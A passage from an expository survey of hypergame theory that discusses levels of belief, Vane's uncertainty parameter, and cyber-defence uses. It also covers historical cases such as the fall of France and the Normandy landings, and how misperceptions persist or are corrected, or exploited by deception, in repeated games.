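The main advantage over a fixed level is that A can be unsure which level it is at. If A puts all the weight on an unaware B and has no fear of being outguessed, it buys the supplier, as in the second-level hypergame. As that weight falls, less fear should be enough to deter A. If the weight is w, A should buy only when g, its fear of being outguessed, is below w/(2 + w), which is 1/3 for w = 1, 1/5 for w = 1/2 and 1/21 for w = 1/10.

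In the formula, A's choice also depends heavily on g. At g = 0, A should buy the supplier if it has any suspicion that B has missed it, because a fully informed B is assumed to play the mix that leaves A indifferent. That assumption favours A, since in the Bayesian game an informed B responds to A's suspicions and A gains nothing at even odds. In the hypergame normal form, g has to account for the possibility that B responds this way, along with every other way A's beliefs might be wrong.

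Researchers have not agreed on how to measure g. Kovach and colleagues describe it as the planner's own estimate of the chance of being outguessed. Vane (2005) calls it uncertainty and relates it to ignorance of what is causing events. The two can differ, since A might know very little about B and still be confident that B isn't clever enough to outguess A. The best defence of g is that a planner seldom needs an exact value. Vane plots the HEU of every plan from g = 0 to g = 1, so the planner only has to judge which side of a crossing point g is on. That is easy in the original mall example, where the lines for the best two plans never cross, but hard for an adviser to A who thinks g is between 0.1 and 0.3.

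The method also does not predict the whole conflict, because it takes B's behaviour as an input when recommending a plan to A. To explain why both sides acted as they did, a historian would need a second table from B's side, and the form has no rule for connecting the two. The form also does not record whether B is unaware of the purchase or only thinks it unlikely.

In *Game theoretic and decision theoretic agents*, Parsons and Wooldridge (2000) called the approach "a strict generalisation of both game theory and decision theory". This is easy to accept for decision theory, because at g = 0 the method is ordinary expected-utility maximisation, but harder to accept for game theory outside zero-sum games. If A puts all the weight on B's equilibrium strategy and sets g to 0, every combination of Online and Supplier has the same HEU, so the method gives A no reason to choose the equilibrium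 mix. If g is any higher, the mix of 5/6 and 1/6 is better.

### Tests and software

Vane compared the four kinds of plan as g rises. In Kovach and colleagues' account, modelling the opponent is best when g is low, picking a subgame is best for a short range above that, and equilibrium play is best from then on. Weighting subgames is never best. The order is different in the firms' game, where Supplier is best up to g = 0.2, equilibrium play is best from 0.2 to 0.25, and weighting subgames is best above that. Vane's ranking is therefore not a general rule, and a planner should calculate all four.

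Trencsenyi and colleagues conclude from Vane's analysis that these plans can outperform equilibrium play when the planner's beliefs about the opponent are accurate. This is nearly true by definition, since a best response to a correct forecast can't do worse than any other plan. The practical value of these plans depends on how often planners' beliefs are that accurate, which can't be determined from calculations on a table.

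Later work at the US Air Force Institute of Technology applied hypergames to computer networks. Gibson (2013), in *Applied Hypergame Theory for Network Defense*, wanted a basis for defences that adapt to misperception and misinformation, and found signs that hypergames were useful for this. The institute's software for the hypergame normal form is the HNF Analysis Tool, or HAT. Kovach's description covers equilibria, belief weights, payoffs, and running and updating a game. Umodu, in *Hypergame Analysis of Cyber Systems*, studied how a network administrator could use HAT to plan the defence of machinery controlled by computers. Such software does the arithmetic, but the administrator still has to supply the weights and choose g.

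*Hypergame Models for Cyber Defense in a Purple Team Setting* (Whitney, 2025), a more recent thesis from the same institute, is less encouraging. It presents five hypergame models that use empirical data, supported by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. One analysis used a hypergame with several stages to follow an attack through the "cyber kill chain", the sequence of steps from first scouting a target to doing the damage. Over the whole sequence, an ordinary Nash equilibrium performed as well as Vane's kind of plan, so a defender in that position could skip the weights and g and lose nothing.

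## How many levels real conflicts need

Most early hypergame studies reconstruct past conflicts. One of them, Bennett and Dando's 1979 study of the fall of France, is a good test of the first two levels because a first-level model explains France's actions but not Germany's.

### The fall of France

In the spring of 1940, the French high command expected Germany either to assault the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the border between the two countries, or to go around it through Belgium in the north. As Brumley describes it, the French planned to intercept an attack in the north and to bring troops back south if the attack fell on the Maginot Line. The high command thought a major attack through the Ardennes, the wooded hills between these two routes, would be too difficult. In May, Germany attacked through the Ardennes while French troops were moving north, and France signed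 an armistice in June.

Trencsenyi reconstructs Bennett and Dando's hypergame with three options for each side. It assumes that both high commands judged the outcomes equally well, and that any outcome good for one is equally bad for the other. Germany's number comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
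|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is Germany's table. France's table has only the first two rows and columns, because France doesn't expect an attack through the Ardennes and so doesn't plan a counter-attack there.

In France's table, Germany does better attacking in the north than at the Maginot Line, whatever France does. France's best response is to reinforce the north, so the only equilibrium is (3, 2), where Germany attacks in the north and France has reinforced it. Bennett and Dando concluded that the French plan could not be faulted on game-theoretic grounds, since it covered every attack France had in mind.

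In a first-level hypergame, Germany assumes that France sees the whole table, so it can't count on a weakly defended Ardennes. France's best response to an attack there is the counter-attack, which leaves Germany with 2. In every equilibrium of the full table, Germany attacks the north and gets 3. The first-level prediction is therefore that Germany attacks the north, where France expects the attack and is ready for it.

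The model produces the attack that actually happened only if Germany knows what France expects. Germany then predicts that France will reinforce the north, so its best response is to attack through the Ardennes.

| Model | Germany attacks | France | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the full table | The north | Counter-attack ready | 3, 2 |
| First level | The north | Reinforces the north | 3, 2 |
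| Second level, with Germany informed | The Ardennes | Reinforces the north | 5, 0 |

The first level explains why a competent French command would send its troops north, but not why Germany chose the one attack that made this a disaster. As with the two firms, the blind spot does France no harm in the model until Germany finds out about it.

A good guess that France would reinforce the north could have been enough for Germany to choose the Ardennes. Compared with a northern attack, going through the Ardennes scores two points more for Germany if France reinforces the north and one point less if France does anything else. It is therefore the better attack if Germany thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that France will reinforce the north. The points are only rankings, so the exact threshold means little.

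The subject of the guess matters, though. Suppose Germany knew that France had no counter-attack ready but thought that France could see the threat to the Ardennes. France would then prefer to reinforce the Maginot Line, which gives it 2 instead of 0 against an Ardennes attack. Germany would respond by attacking the north, France would move north, and Germany would prefer the Ardennes again. As in the firms' full table, this chase has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Germany can be confident in attacking through the Ardennes only if it knows that France isn't expecting an attack there, or if it has learned the French plan directly. Bennett and Dando assumed that the Germans had intelligence about French strategy.

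The missing row also leaves open what kind of mistake France made. By Brumley's account, France had considered an attack through the Ardennes and dismissed it as infeasible, which isn't unawareness in the strict sense. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a review of the historian's book on the campaign, May thought the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German intentions, both politically and militarily. An analyst who agreed with May could put the Ardennes row back into France's table and have France believe that Germany ranked such an attack very low. If France still had no counter-attack in mind, it would reinforce the north as before, so its decision doesn't show which mistake it made.

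### Ranked outcomes and likely replies

Many later studies use conflict analysis, a method that Fraser and Hipel set out in a 1984 book. It needs only rankings, and it takes account of how an opponent might reply to a move. Brumley describes the steps:

1. List every player's options. A player either takes an option or doesn't, so n options give 2ⁿ combinations.
2. Remove the combinations that can't happen, such as one army attacking in two places.
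3. Rank the remaining outcomes for each player, from best to worst.
4. Find the outcomes that are sequentially stable for each player, which means that any better outcome the player could move to alone would provoke a reply that suits the opponent and cancels the gain.
5. Look for outcomes that are stable for everyone. These are the equilibria.

Fraser and Hipel also applied this to the fall of France, leaving out the French counter-attack. The five remaining options give 32 combinations, but only six are possible if each side chooses exactly one. In the rankings below, 1 is the best outcome. France's ranking is the one it would have if it knew about the Ardennes route.

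| France reinforces | Germany attacks | Germany's ranking | France's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north | The Ardennes | 1 | 5 |
| The Maginot Line | The north | 2 | 6 |
| The Maginot Line | The Ardennes | 3 | 4 |
| The north | The north | 4 | 3 |
| The north | The Maginot Line | 5 | 2 |
| The Maginot Line | The Maginot Line | 6 | 1 |

The top row shows what happened. Germany has its best outcome and stays put. France would do slightly better by returning to the Maginot Line, but Germany could reply by attacking the north, which would leave France with its worst outcome. France therefore stays put too, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is an Ardennes attack while France reinforces the Maginot Line. Germany would rather attack the north in that case, but France could reply by moving north, which would leave Germany worse off than before.

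With these rankings and this idea of stability, the historical outcome is an equilibrium even in an ordinary game where France knows about the Ardennes, so the model doesn't need misperception. This result depends on how France ranks its two worst outcomes. In Trencsenyi's table, an Ardennes attack when France has gone north is worse for France than a northern attack when France is at the Maginot Line. Under that ranking, Germany's reply would not deter France from moving, and the historical outcome would be unstable. The result also assumes that armies can change fronts in time to reply to each other, which is doubtful for a campaign as fast as this one.

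This method solves a hypergame by merging the players' rankings. In Brumley's description, each player's ranking comes from the game as that player sees it. France's ranking contains neither Ardennes outcome, so both count as stable for France. The merged game has the same two equilibria as before, both with an attack through the Ardennes. To learn that France would be in the north, the analyst has to look at France's own game, where the only equilibrium is an attack on a reinforced north.

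The merged game leaves out what Germany believes about France's view, so a first-level and a second-level hypergame with the same rankings have the same overall equilibria. The extra level changes only what each side expects to happen. But under the procedure for a single simultaneous choice, Germany's knowledge determines where it attacks. An analyst who says a conflict needs a second level should therefore also say which solution method requires it.

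Hypergames at every level have at least one outcome that is stable for all the players in Fraser and Hipel's sense, according to a 1989 proof by Wang and co-authors that Kovach and colleagues report. It follows that some outcome is also stable in a weaker sense, which counts any possible reply as a deterrent, even one that would hurt the player who makes it. Weak hyper-Nash equilibria always exist too, but sometimes only in mixed strategies, which are hard to justify when preferences are only ranked. A guaranteed equilibrium is useful to an analyst who has to report something to a client. But since every model of this kind has one, finding it is no evidence that the model is right.

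### The Normandy landings

Before the landings of June 1944, the Allies tried to persuade Germany that the main invasion would come at Calais and that any landing in Normandy would be a feint. According to Brumley, they let the Germans find out that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais region, and they broadcast messages directing German pilots there. *A procedure for analyzing hypergames* (Takahashi, Fraser and Hipel, 1984) treated the landings as a third-level hypergame.

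The Allies can land in Normandy or at Calais, and Germany can defend one or the other. Both sides know all these options but are wrong about each other's preferences. The eight games again reduce to six different views, each with a single equilibrium.

| View | The Allies land in | Germany defends |
|---|---|---|
| What the Allies see | Normandy | Calais |
| What the Allies think Germany sees | Calais | Calais |
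| What the Allies think Germany thinks the Allies see | Calais | Normandy |
| What Germany sees | Calais | Calais |
| What Germany thinks the Allies see | Calais | Normandy |
| What Germany thinks the Allies think Germany sees | Normandy | Normandy |

The Allies are right about what Germany expects. They also know that Germany wrongly believes it has fooled them into thinking the defenders will be in Normandy. Germany doesn't realise that the Allies know this. In the overall equilibrium, the Allies land in Normandy while Germany defends Calais, as happened.

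A much simpler model, a first-level hypergame built from each side's own ranking, predicts the same landing and defence. The Allies rank every outcome with a landing in Normandy above every outcome with a landing at Calais. Germany's three best outcomes are the ones in which it defends Calais, including the one where the Allies land in Normandy. Neither side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. The third level adds only an account of what each side believed.

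Germany's ranking makes sense only if Germany takes the Normandy landing for a feint, because no one defending a coast would want to be at Calais while the main invasion arrived in Normandy. The analyst has therefore built the deception's success into the ranking before the analysis begins. If the analyst had instead modelled the Allies as wanting to land where the defenders weren't, and Germany as wanting to be where the Allies landed, neither side could have chosen without forecasting the other's move. The Allies would then have decided where to land based on what they knew about German expectations, and the model would have needed at least a second level.

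The evidence is also stronger for the second level than for the third. The maps and the broadcasts show that the Allies were trying to shape Germany's view, which is good reason to use a second-level model. They don't show that Germany thought it had deceived the Allies in return, and an analyst would need German records to support that part of the third level. Brumley's program reproduced the published equilibria of all eight games, but this checks only the calculations, not whether the players held the beliefs the models assign to them.

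### Oil tankers and the Falklands

Giesen and Bennett's oil-shipping study examines a business dispute in which the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis nearly went bankrupt. In 1954 he signed an agreement to carry oil from Saudi Arabia, and the big oil companies responded by boycotting his tankers. Giesen and Bennett wanted to illustrate and validate predictions of the hypergame model, and they used two simple criteria for what players would choose and which outcomes would be stable. The study appeared before analysts had settled on numbered levels. Its main finding is that decisions that look stupid are rational given what the players perceived and knew, which a first-level model can show. A second level would be needed only to show that one party had recognised another's mistake and used it.

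In 1988, Hipel, Wang and Fraser published a hypergame study of the 1982 war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, or Malvinas. According to Kovach and colleagues, the study contains separate hypergames for three points in the conflict and shows how misperceptions led to an outcome that no side had expected. When a situation changes quickly, following it over time in this way may be more useful than adding another level of belief. However, Kovach and colleagues point out that the three analyses don't really model time. Each stands alone, so the study doesn't show how events at one point shaped beliefs at the next.

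The Falklands war can also be explained without hypergames. *Game tree analysis of international crises* uses ordinary game trees, in which two countries move in three stages, and finds that these trees can explain the outcome whether or not the parties have perfect information about each other's likely actions. If a model without misjudgement leads to the same outcome, the outcome alone is not evidence for the hypergame, though both sides may well have misjudged each other in 1982.

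In both the oil-shipping and the Falklands studies, the analysts wrote down the parties' preferences years after their actions were known.

### What a fitted story proves

An analyst who knows the outcome can easily choose perceptions that lead to it. Kovach and colleagues give the known outcome as one reason past conflicts suit hypergame analysis, and they describe how analysts define the game each side perceived to show that its choice was rational. Studies found that the French command and the parties to the tanker dispute acted rationally given their perceptions, and Said and Hartley's 1982 study of the 1973 Middle East war found the same of every participant. Because the method can nearly always reach this conclusion, reaching it doesn't provide much evidence that the players were rational.

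Trencsenyi has automated the search for such perceptions and calls the method hypergame rationalisation. The program starts with the base game and the moves the players made. It generates every subjective game the analyst allows, keeps those in which the moves fit an equilibrium, and combines them into hypergames. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, it produced the 4 first-level and 16 second-level hypergames described earlier, in which every player is altruistic or cooperative.

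An analyst who observed two people cooperating would therefore have 16 second-level explanations to choose from, and the cooperation itself wouldn't favour any of them. With all four attitudes that the program allows (self-interested, altruistic, hostile and cooperative), every other outcome has an explanation too. Each player has one of the four and expects one of the four from the opponent, which gives 16 possible subjective games per player and 256 pairs. Applying Trencsenyi's test for a strong equilibrium to each outcome gives these totals:

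| Outcome | Subjective games per player that fit | Second-level hypergames that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 16 |
| Both defect | 9 | 81 |
| Only player 1 defects | 2 | 4 |
| Only player 2 defects | 2 | 4 |

The search would find a way to make anything the players did look rational, so a successful fit tells us almost nothing about what they were thinking unless there is other evidence of their attitudes.

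Trencsenyi's search on the fall of France is more informative because it lets much less vary. It fixes the payoffs and France's two-option game in advance, and varies what Germany thinks France can do. When Germany considers all three of its own attacks, there are seven possible sets of French options, and only one makes the Ardennes attack part of a pure-strategy equilibrium. In that one, Germany believes France can only reinforce the north. A historian could check this claim against German intelligence files. But it isn't fully independent of the outcome, because the payoffs came from analysts who already knew who had won.

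The objection is more serious for deeper models because every added level gives the analyst more beliefs to adjust. If a first-level and a third-level model fit an outcome equally well, the fit supports the third-level model less, unless documents support the additional beliefs.

Players' rankings of the outcomes can matter as much as the number of levels. Fraser and Hipel modelled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an ordinary game, a first-level hypergame and a second-level hypergame. The ordinary game has two equilibria. In one, the historical outcome, the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union withdraws its missiles. In the other, the Soviet Union withdraws them although the United States does nothing. Brumley then changed the rankings to make the United States more aggressive and the Soviet Union more stubborn, without giving either side any misperceptions. This reversed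 the main result, and the only equilibrium became a blockade with the missiles still in place. An analyst who has to guess at the rankings therefore can't learn much by adding another level.

One way to meet the objection is to record people's judgements before the outcome is known. *Conflict Resolution and the Falkland Islands Invasions* did this with a different method, the analytic hierarchy process, which combines judgements about a problem and weighs the costs and benefits of possible policies. The judgements came from a group of international business people who met before the British fleet reached the islands. They weren't the decision-makers, so their views are poor evidence of what either government wanted, but nobody could have adjusted those views to fit the result of the war. A hypergame analyst could do the same by writing down each side's options, rankings and beliefs, and the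 predictions that follow, while a conflict is still going on.

### Trials on live problems

Many hypergame analysts would reply that building a model can help people understand a conflict even if it doesn't prove what caused the outcome. Bennett and Huxham made much the same argument in defence of simple models. If the aim is understanding, the right test is whether the model helps someone facing a decision.

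In *Shipping in crisis*, Bennett, Huxham and Dando (1981) reported what they called a trial run of this kind. According to Kovach and colleagues, staff of a British shipping company had invited Bennett's team to study an ongoing crisis. Shipbuilding had grown quickly before the 1973 oil crisis, and developing countries were building their own fleets. The analysis helped show how differently the countries involved were responding. Japan, for example, could use its profitable industries to support its shipyards and keep building through the depression, while some developing countries had lower labour costs than Britain.

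Two years after the analysis, Bennett and colleagues reviewed how accurate and useful it had been, given what had happened since. They concluded that it had played a valuable role in building an understanding of the problem. They had built the model before they knew how the crisis would develop, which avoids the worst of the objection about modelling after the fact. The evidence is still modest, because the analysts were assessing their own work on a single case, and a better understanding is harder to verify than a correct forecast. They also did not compare the analysis with a simpler method, so the benefit may have come from careful thought about shipping rather than from modelling each party's view separately.

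A 1980 study of football hooliganism in Britain shows another way to choose the games. Bennett and co-authors built several possible games between fans and the authorities from empirical studies of how the two sides behaved. Important factors included how fans interpreted the authorities' preparations for trouble, and how the authorities interpreted fans who were only playing at being hooligans. The analysts advised the authorities to be more tolerant. This advice depends on each side misreading the other, and researchers can look for such misreadings in the field before there is an outcome to explain.

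Huxham and Bennett (1985), in *Floating ideas*, tried hypergames on one person's decision. They combined the models with cognitive maps, diagrams of how someone's ideas and reasons connect. According to Kovach and colleagues, the analysts planned to draw the maps first and extract the players, outcomes and preferences from them. This proved difficult, so they set out the problem as a hypergame and used small maps to explore particular outcomes. The maps recorded the arguments behind the model, which a table of rankings leaves out.

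Huxham and Bennett found it hard to generalise from one experiment, but thought adding maps would probably be an improvement. The experiment also exposed deficiencies in the game models. A written record of reasons helps an analyst decide how many levels to use. If the client says a rival has overlooked something, the analyst can ask how the client knows, and leave out the second level if there is no good answer.

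## Whether mistaken views survive repeated play

In a first-level hypergame, nobody notices that the players see different games. This is plausible for a single choice, but players who meet repeatedly can compare their forecasts with what happens. A first-level model can remain accurate only if those forecasts keep coming true.

### Two mistakes that confirm each other

Suppose two players each choose X or Y. Each gets 3 if both choose X and 2 if both choose Y. If they choose differently, the one who chose X gets 0 and the one who chose Y gets 1.

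| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

This base game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both choose X and one where both choose Y. But suppose each player wrongly believes that Y is always best for the other. Player 1 might think, for example, that player 2 gets 3 for choosing Y alone and only 1 when both choose X. Player 1's subjective game is then:

| | X | Y |
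|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 expects player 2 to choose Y, and the best response to Y is Y. Player 2 makes the same mistake about player 1 and also chooses Y. Both see the move they predicted and get the payoff of 2 they expected, so they do the same in the next round. They never both choose X, which would give each of them 3.

An outcome like this is stable under misperception. Write x_A and x_B for the moves that players A and B actually make, and p(A, x_B) for the move that A expects from B. For Bakker and colleagues, stability requires both forecasts to be right:

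x_B = p(A, x_B) and x_A = p(B, x_A).

The two subjective games can still differ, as they do here. When each player's move and forecast come from the same equilibrium of their own game, the outcome is a strong hyper-Nash equilibrium, which Sasaki and Kijima call a "stable hyper Nash equilibrium".

Bakker and colleagues add that more levels of belief would not necessarily change such an outcome. Suppose player 1 learns what player 2 really wants and what player 2 wrongly believes. Player 1 then knows that player 2 is about to choose Y, so Y is still player 1's best choice for this round. The knowledge is useful only if player 1 cares about later rounds. Player 1 loses two points by trying X alone for one round, but gains one point in every later round if player 2 then joins in. If player 2 switches to X in the next round, player 1 gains overall when at least three rounds remain after the trial.

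An analyst who sees two people choose Y for years can't conclude that either is mistaken. Both choosing Y is also an equilibrium of the base game, so players who understood each other's preferences perfectly could still be stuck choosing Y, because each expects the other to keep choosing it.

### What keeps a mistake in place

A player can also learn about a mistake without being surprised by the outcome. Sasaki and Kijima distinguish between information a player looks for and information that arrives anyway, as when the other player's friend tells him what she really likes. People look for information when the outcome is unexpected, but also when they expected it and resent it. So for a misperception to last indefinitely, Sasaki and Kijima assume that players receive only information they seek and that both accept the outcome without frustration.

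Mistaken views can survive repeated play when the outcome matches what both players expect, as in another version of the couple choosing between boxing and a concert. He now thinks that she is happiest when she shares his hobby, while she still thinks that he has no interest in the concert. Both go to the boxing, meet as expected and do the same on every later date. She would rather be at the concert, and if he doesn't appreciate her sacrifice, she may eventually become frustrated enough to tell him. In the earlier version, each sat alone at the other's favourite event, so one date showed them both that something was wrong.

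His subjective game also has an equilibrium in which they meet at the concert. If he aimed for it, he would sit there alone while she waited at the boxing. Sasaki and Kijima avoid this by assuming that players don't choose an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. The existence of a stable outcome doesn't by itself keep the players' views in place, so a modeller also has to show that they would reach it.

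Correcting a mistake doesn't always help. The players who choose Y would gain from learning the truth, but Sasaki and Kijima point out that the couple at the boxing may be happy as they are. If they knew each other's real preferences, they might start arguing about where to go.

### Holding back

In *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames*, Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen (2015) study situations in which everybody wants the same thing but nobody acts on it. Their main example is a Finnish couple who would both like a more romantic marriage. The husband doesn't buy roses because he thinks his wife has lost interest in romance, and she thinks the same about him.

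Each partner ranks mutual romance highest (4), followed by being unromantic towards a romantic partner (3), mutual coolness (2) and making an effort alone (1). Each also believes that the other prefers to be unromantic whatever happens. Both therefore hold back, and each takes the other's behaviour as confirmation of that belief. The same thing can happen in business when a firm doesn't listen closely to its customers because they say little, and they say little because the firm doesn't seem to listen.

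Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the husband treat his view of the marriage as a hypothesis that experience has not yet refuted, and try something new. If he buys roses, his wife sees him do something she thought he would never want to do. She may change her mind about him and respond. He can try this without first knowing her preferences or drawing up a payoff table.

If she really prefers an unromantic marriage, the roses will surprise her slightly and change nothing. He can't tell in advance which situation he is in. The paper also leaves open why someone who maximises utility would take the risk, since in the husband's own table buying roses is worth 1 and holding back is worth 2. He would have to act on a sense that he might be missing something, and standard theory has no settled way to model that. The paper explains how people could get stuck, but has no data on how often they do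 or how often a gesture frees them.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Economists have a similar concept called self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player best responds to their beliefs about what the others will do, and everything the player observes matches those beliefs. *Sophisticated reasoning, learning, and equilibrium in repeated games with imperfect feedback* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2024) says that early authors also used the names "conjectural equilibrium" and "subjective equilibrium" for concepts like this.

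In one of their examples, a player can enter a game or stay out. She stays out because she thinks the other player would probably respond in a way that hurts her. She may be wrong, but she will never see his response as long as she stays out. Unlike the husband and wife, these two players can agree on every payoff. Her mistake is about what he would do. A hypergame also models what she thinks he wants, which gives a reason for such a belief.

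Mistakes can survive more easily when players don't see each other's moves. In another example from Battigalli and Bordoli, two people each pick one of four places in a line, numbered 1 to 4, and want to be as close together as possible. Afterwards each learns only how far apart they were.

Suppose one person is at place 2 and the other at place 3. The person at 2 learns that the distance is 1, so the other must be at 1 or 3. If both seem equally likely, moving to either would also give an average distance of 1, so there is no reason to move. The person at 3 reasons in the same way about 2 and 4. They can therefore stay one step apart indefinitely. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because either could close the gap by moving, and it could not last if they saw each other's choices.

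Here, thinking harder about the other person can solve the problem. Someone at place 1 who learned that the distance was 1 would know the other was at 2 and go there. The person at 2 can therefore rule out place 1 and conclude that the other is at 3. This reasoning works because the two agree on the payoffs. It doesn't help the players who keep choosing Y, because in each player's subjective game, Y is what the other should choose.

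When people learn from one another, even slight misperceptions can badly damage what they learn in the long run, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) found in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023), in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, modelled two producers whose output affects the environment and showed that being wrong about the other player's error can also change the outcome significantly. So in long relationships, what A thinks B believes can matter even if A never uses it to plan a surprise.

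### When one move ends the ignorance

The entrant's secret is much less durable. Suppose the two firms meet in one market after another, each market has its own supplier, and A knows that B has never thought of buying the supplier. A buys the supplier in the first market and receives 5. B now knows about the option, so from the second market on both firms see the full table and A's average payoff falls to 10/3.

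Keeping the secret for later makes sense for A only if a later market is worth considerably more than the present one. Until then, A would sell online while B offers the discount, which gives A only 3 per market, less than the 10/3 it can expect against an informed B.

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes discovery from ordinary learning. Learning rules out possibilities, while discovery adds one the player had not thought of. In Schipper's first example, a manager delegates a task, unaware of one of the employee's possible actions. The employee takes that action, gets a payoff of 10 and leaves the manager with nothing. Next time, the manager does the work herself. Schipper argues that the original outcome shouldn't be called an equilibrium in the sense of a resting point, because playing it once changes the manager's view of the game.

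Players may still see different games after one of them makes a discovery. In Schipper's second example, each player is at first unaware of one of the other's actions. The manager soon discovers the employee's action, but she can use her own hidden action only after a move that the employee has no reason to make. He therefore never discovers her action, although it would benefit them both, and she has no way to tell him about it within the game.

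Schipper proves that for every finite game of this kind, some course of rational play leads to a point where nobody discovers anything more, though the players' views of the game may still differ. The proof assumes that players care only about the current round, so it doesn't cover a player who tries something new or hides an option to gain in later rounds.

### Reading preferences from moves

In between lasting ignorance and sudden discovery, players may correct their views a little at a time. Gharesifard and Cortés (2010), in *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames*, study a player who updates beliefs about an opponent's preferences by watching the opponent's moves. Their swap rule works as follows:

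1. The opponent makes a move that changes the outcome.
2. The player assumes that the opponent prefers the new outcome to the old one.
3. If the player had ranked the old outcome higher for the opponent, the player exchanges the two in the ranking. Otherwise nothing changes.

In this version of the earlier game with X and Y, the players move in turn. Player 1 has chosen X, player 2 has chosen Y, and player 2 now switches to X. Player 1 had thought that player 2 most preferred to be the only one choosing Y. The table shows player 1's view of player 2's ranking, with player 1's choice first in each pair.

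| Rank | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y | X, X |
| 2 | Y, Y | Y, Y |
| 3 | X, X | X, Y |
| 4 | Y, X | Y, X |

In this case a single exchange gives player 1 the correct ranking. In general the rule is slower, but Gharesifard and Cortés prove that it always reduces the mismatch between the player's believed ranking and the true one. We can see why by counting the pairs of outcomes that player 1 has in the wrong order. If the opponent really prefers the new outcome, an exchange corrects that pair, and it can't increase the number of wrong pairs. Four outcomes form six pairs, so player 1 can make at most six exchanges before the ranking stops changing.

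A player's view can stay wrong because a player who follows this rule learns nothing when the opponent doesn't move. If both players start at Y, neither moves and neither ranking improves. The rule can also produce a ranking with inconsistent stability properties. Gharesifard and Cortés modify the rule to avoid this, but they prove that the modified version reduces the mismatch only for a certain class of hypergames.

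The rule also assumes that every move is a sincere attempt to reach a better outcome, so a player who follows it can misread an experiment. Suppose both players are at Y and player 1 tries X as an experiment. Player 2 wrongly concludes that player 1 prefers being alone at X to both being at Y, and the number of wrong pairs in player 2's picture rises from three to four.

The result depends on how far ahead player 2 looks. If player 2 considers only the next outcome, joining player 1 at X raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 3, and the experiment succeeds. But player 2 still believes that player 1 would rather be alone at Y than have both at X. If player 2 also considers player 1's reply, joining seems likely to send player 1 back to Y and leave player 2 with 0, so player 2 stays at Y. Player 1 then gives up and returns to Y, and the rule restores player 2's original view exactly. Giving roses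 once may therefore fail even when both partners want romance.

Play can settle even if the players' views remain inaccurate. Gharesifard and Cortés report in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* that repeated play of a fixed ordinary game always reaches an equilibrium when players take turns and avoid moves that a reply would punish. Under those conditions, the two firms would stop cycling through the full table.

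### Teaching the other player something false

A player who knows how the opponent learns can exploit the swap rule. In *Stealthy strategies*, one player, the deceiver, knows the other's preferences and beliefs. The other player, called the mark, takes every move as sincere. The deceiver wants the mark to stop thinking that a particular move is worthwhile, and can do this by making the mark expect a harmful reply:

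1. The deceiver looks for a reply that would leave the mark worse off than before the unwanted move. If there isn't one, the deception is impossible.
2. Using only moves that the mark would expect, the deceiver guides play to an outcome where the mark is already taking the unwanted action. It must be one that the mark thinks the deceiver likes at least as much as the outcome the unwanted move would lead to.
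3. The deceiver switches from there to the harmful reply. The mark concludes that the deceiver prefers it, and so expects it after the unwanted move too.

The first step already prevents B, the established firm, from convincing A that opening shops is better than selling online, because A earns at least 3 online and at most 2 from shops, whatever B does.

Until the last step, the deceived player sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs. The last move does contradict them, but it leads the player to the false conclusion the deceiver wants, so it doesn't reveal what the deceiver knows. *Stealthy Deception in Hypergames Under Informational Asymmetry* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2014) fully characterises when this deception is possible and gives a method for finding the moves.

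In an example with 50 outcomes, the deceiver's best plan has each side make two moves before the deceptive one. The deceiver estimates a 52 per cent chance that the mark will follow the expected route, and calculates a new route if the mark does something else. The plan also relies on the mark never suspecting a bluff. A first-level model would describe the mark correctly throughout, but a modeller who used it for both players would misread the deceiver's moves as sincere.

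### How many rounds a first-level model can cover

For a repeated conflict, the modeller should keep the forecasts that the five-step procedure discards and compare them with the moves the model predicts. If the forecasts match those moves, the same model can be used for later rounds, provided that the players also receive the payoffs they expect, nobody experiments and no outside information arrives. The modeller should check the payoffs separately because a player can be wrong about those too. Varsos and colleagues, for instance, model players who correct their view of the game step by step when they receive unexpected payoffs.

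The comparison is easy to do by hand in a small game. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied moving target defence, in which a defender keeps changing a computer system so that attackers' information goes out of date. They showed that solving a set of linear equations can establish whether an equilibrium is stable in both the players' strategies and their views of the game.

If the forecasts fail, the first-level model can be used for only one move, and the modeller has to work out what each player has learned before predicting the next move. Sasaki and Kijima note that a surprised player may begin to think about how the other sees the conflict, which requires a higher-level hypergame, or may consider several possible games, which requires a Bayesian one.

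Mixed strategies make the comparison harder, because a forecast can be wrong even when no single move is a surprise. In a series of markets where neither of the two firms knows that their tables differ, A buys the supplier with probability 2/7 in each market. B therefore has a 5/7 chance of remaining unaware after one market, about a 19 per cent chance after five and a 3 per cent chance after ten.

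A may notice a discrepancy even sooner, because it expects B to sign a contract a third of the time but B always offers the discount. If A's forecast were right, five discounts in a row would have only a 13 per cent chance. Once A suspects that B will never sign, it has a reason to buy the supplier every time, and the modeller needs a second level even though B has not yet seen a purchase.

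## What computer models and agent experiments show

An extra level of belief is worth modelling if it improves predictions or decisions enough to justify the work. The direct test is to run the same conflict with and without that level, which is much easier on a computer than in a war or a market. Researchers have built hypergames into control systems, simulated networks and artificial agents, but most of the studies below make other comparisons.

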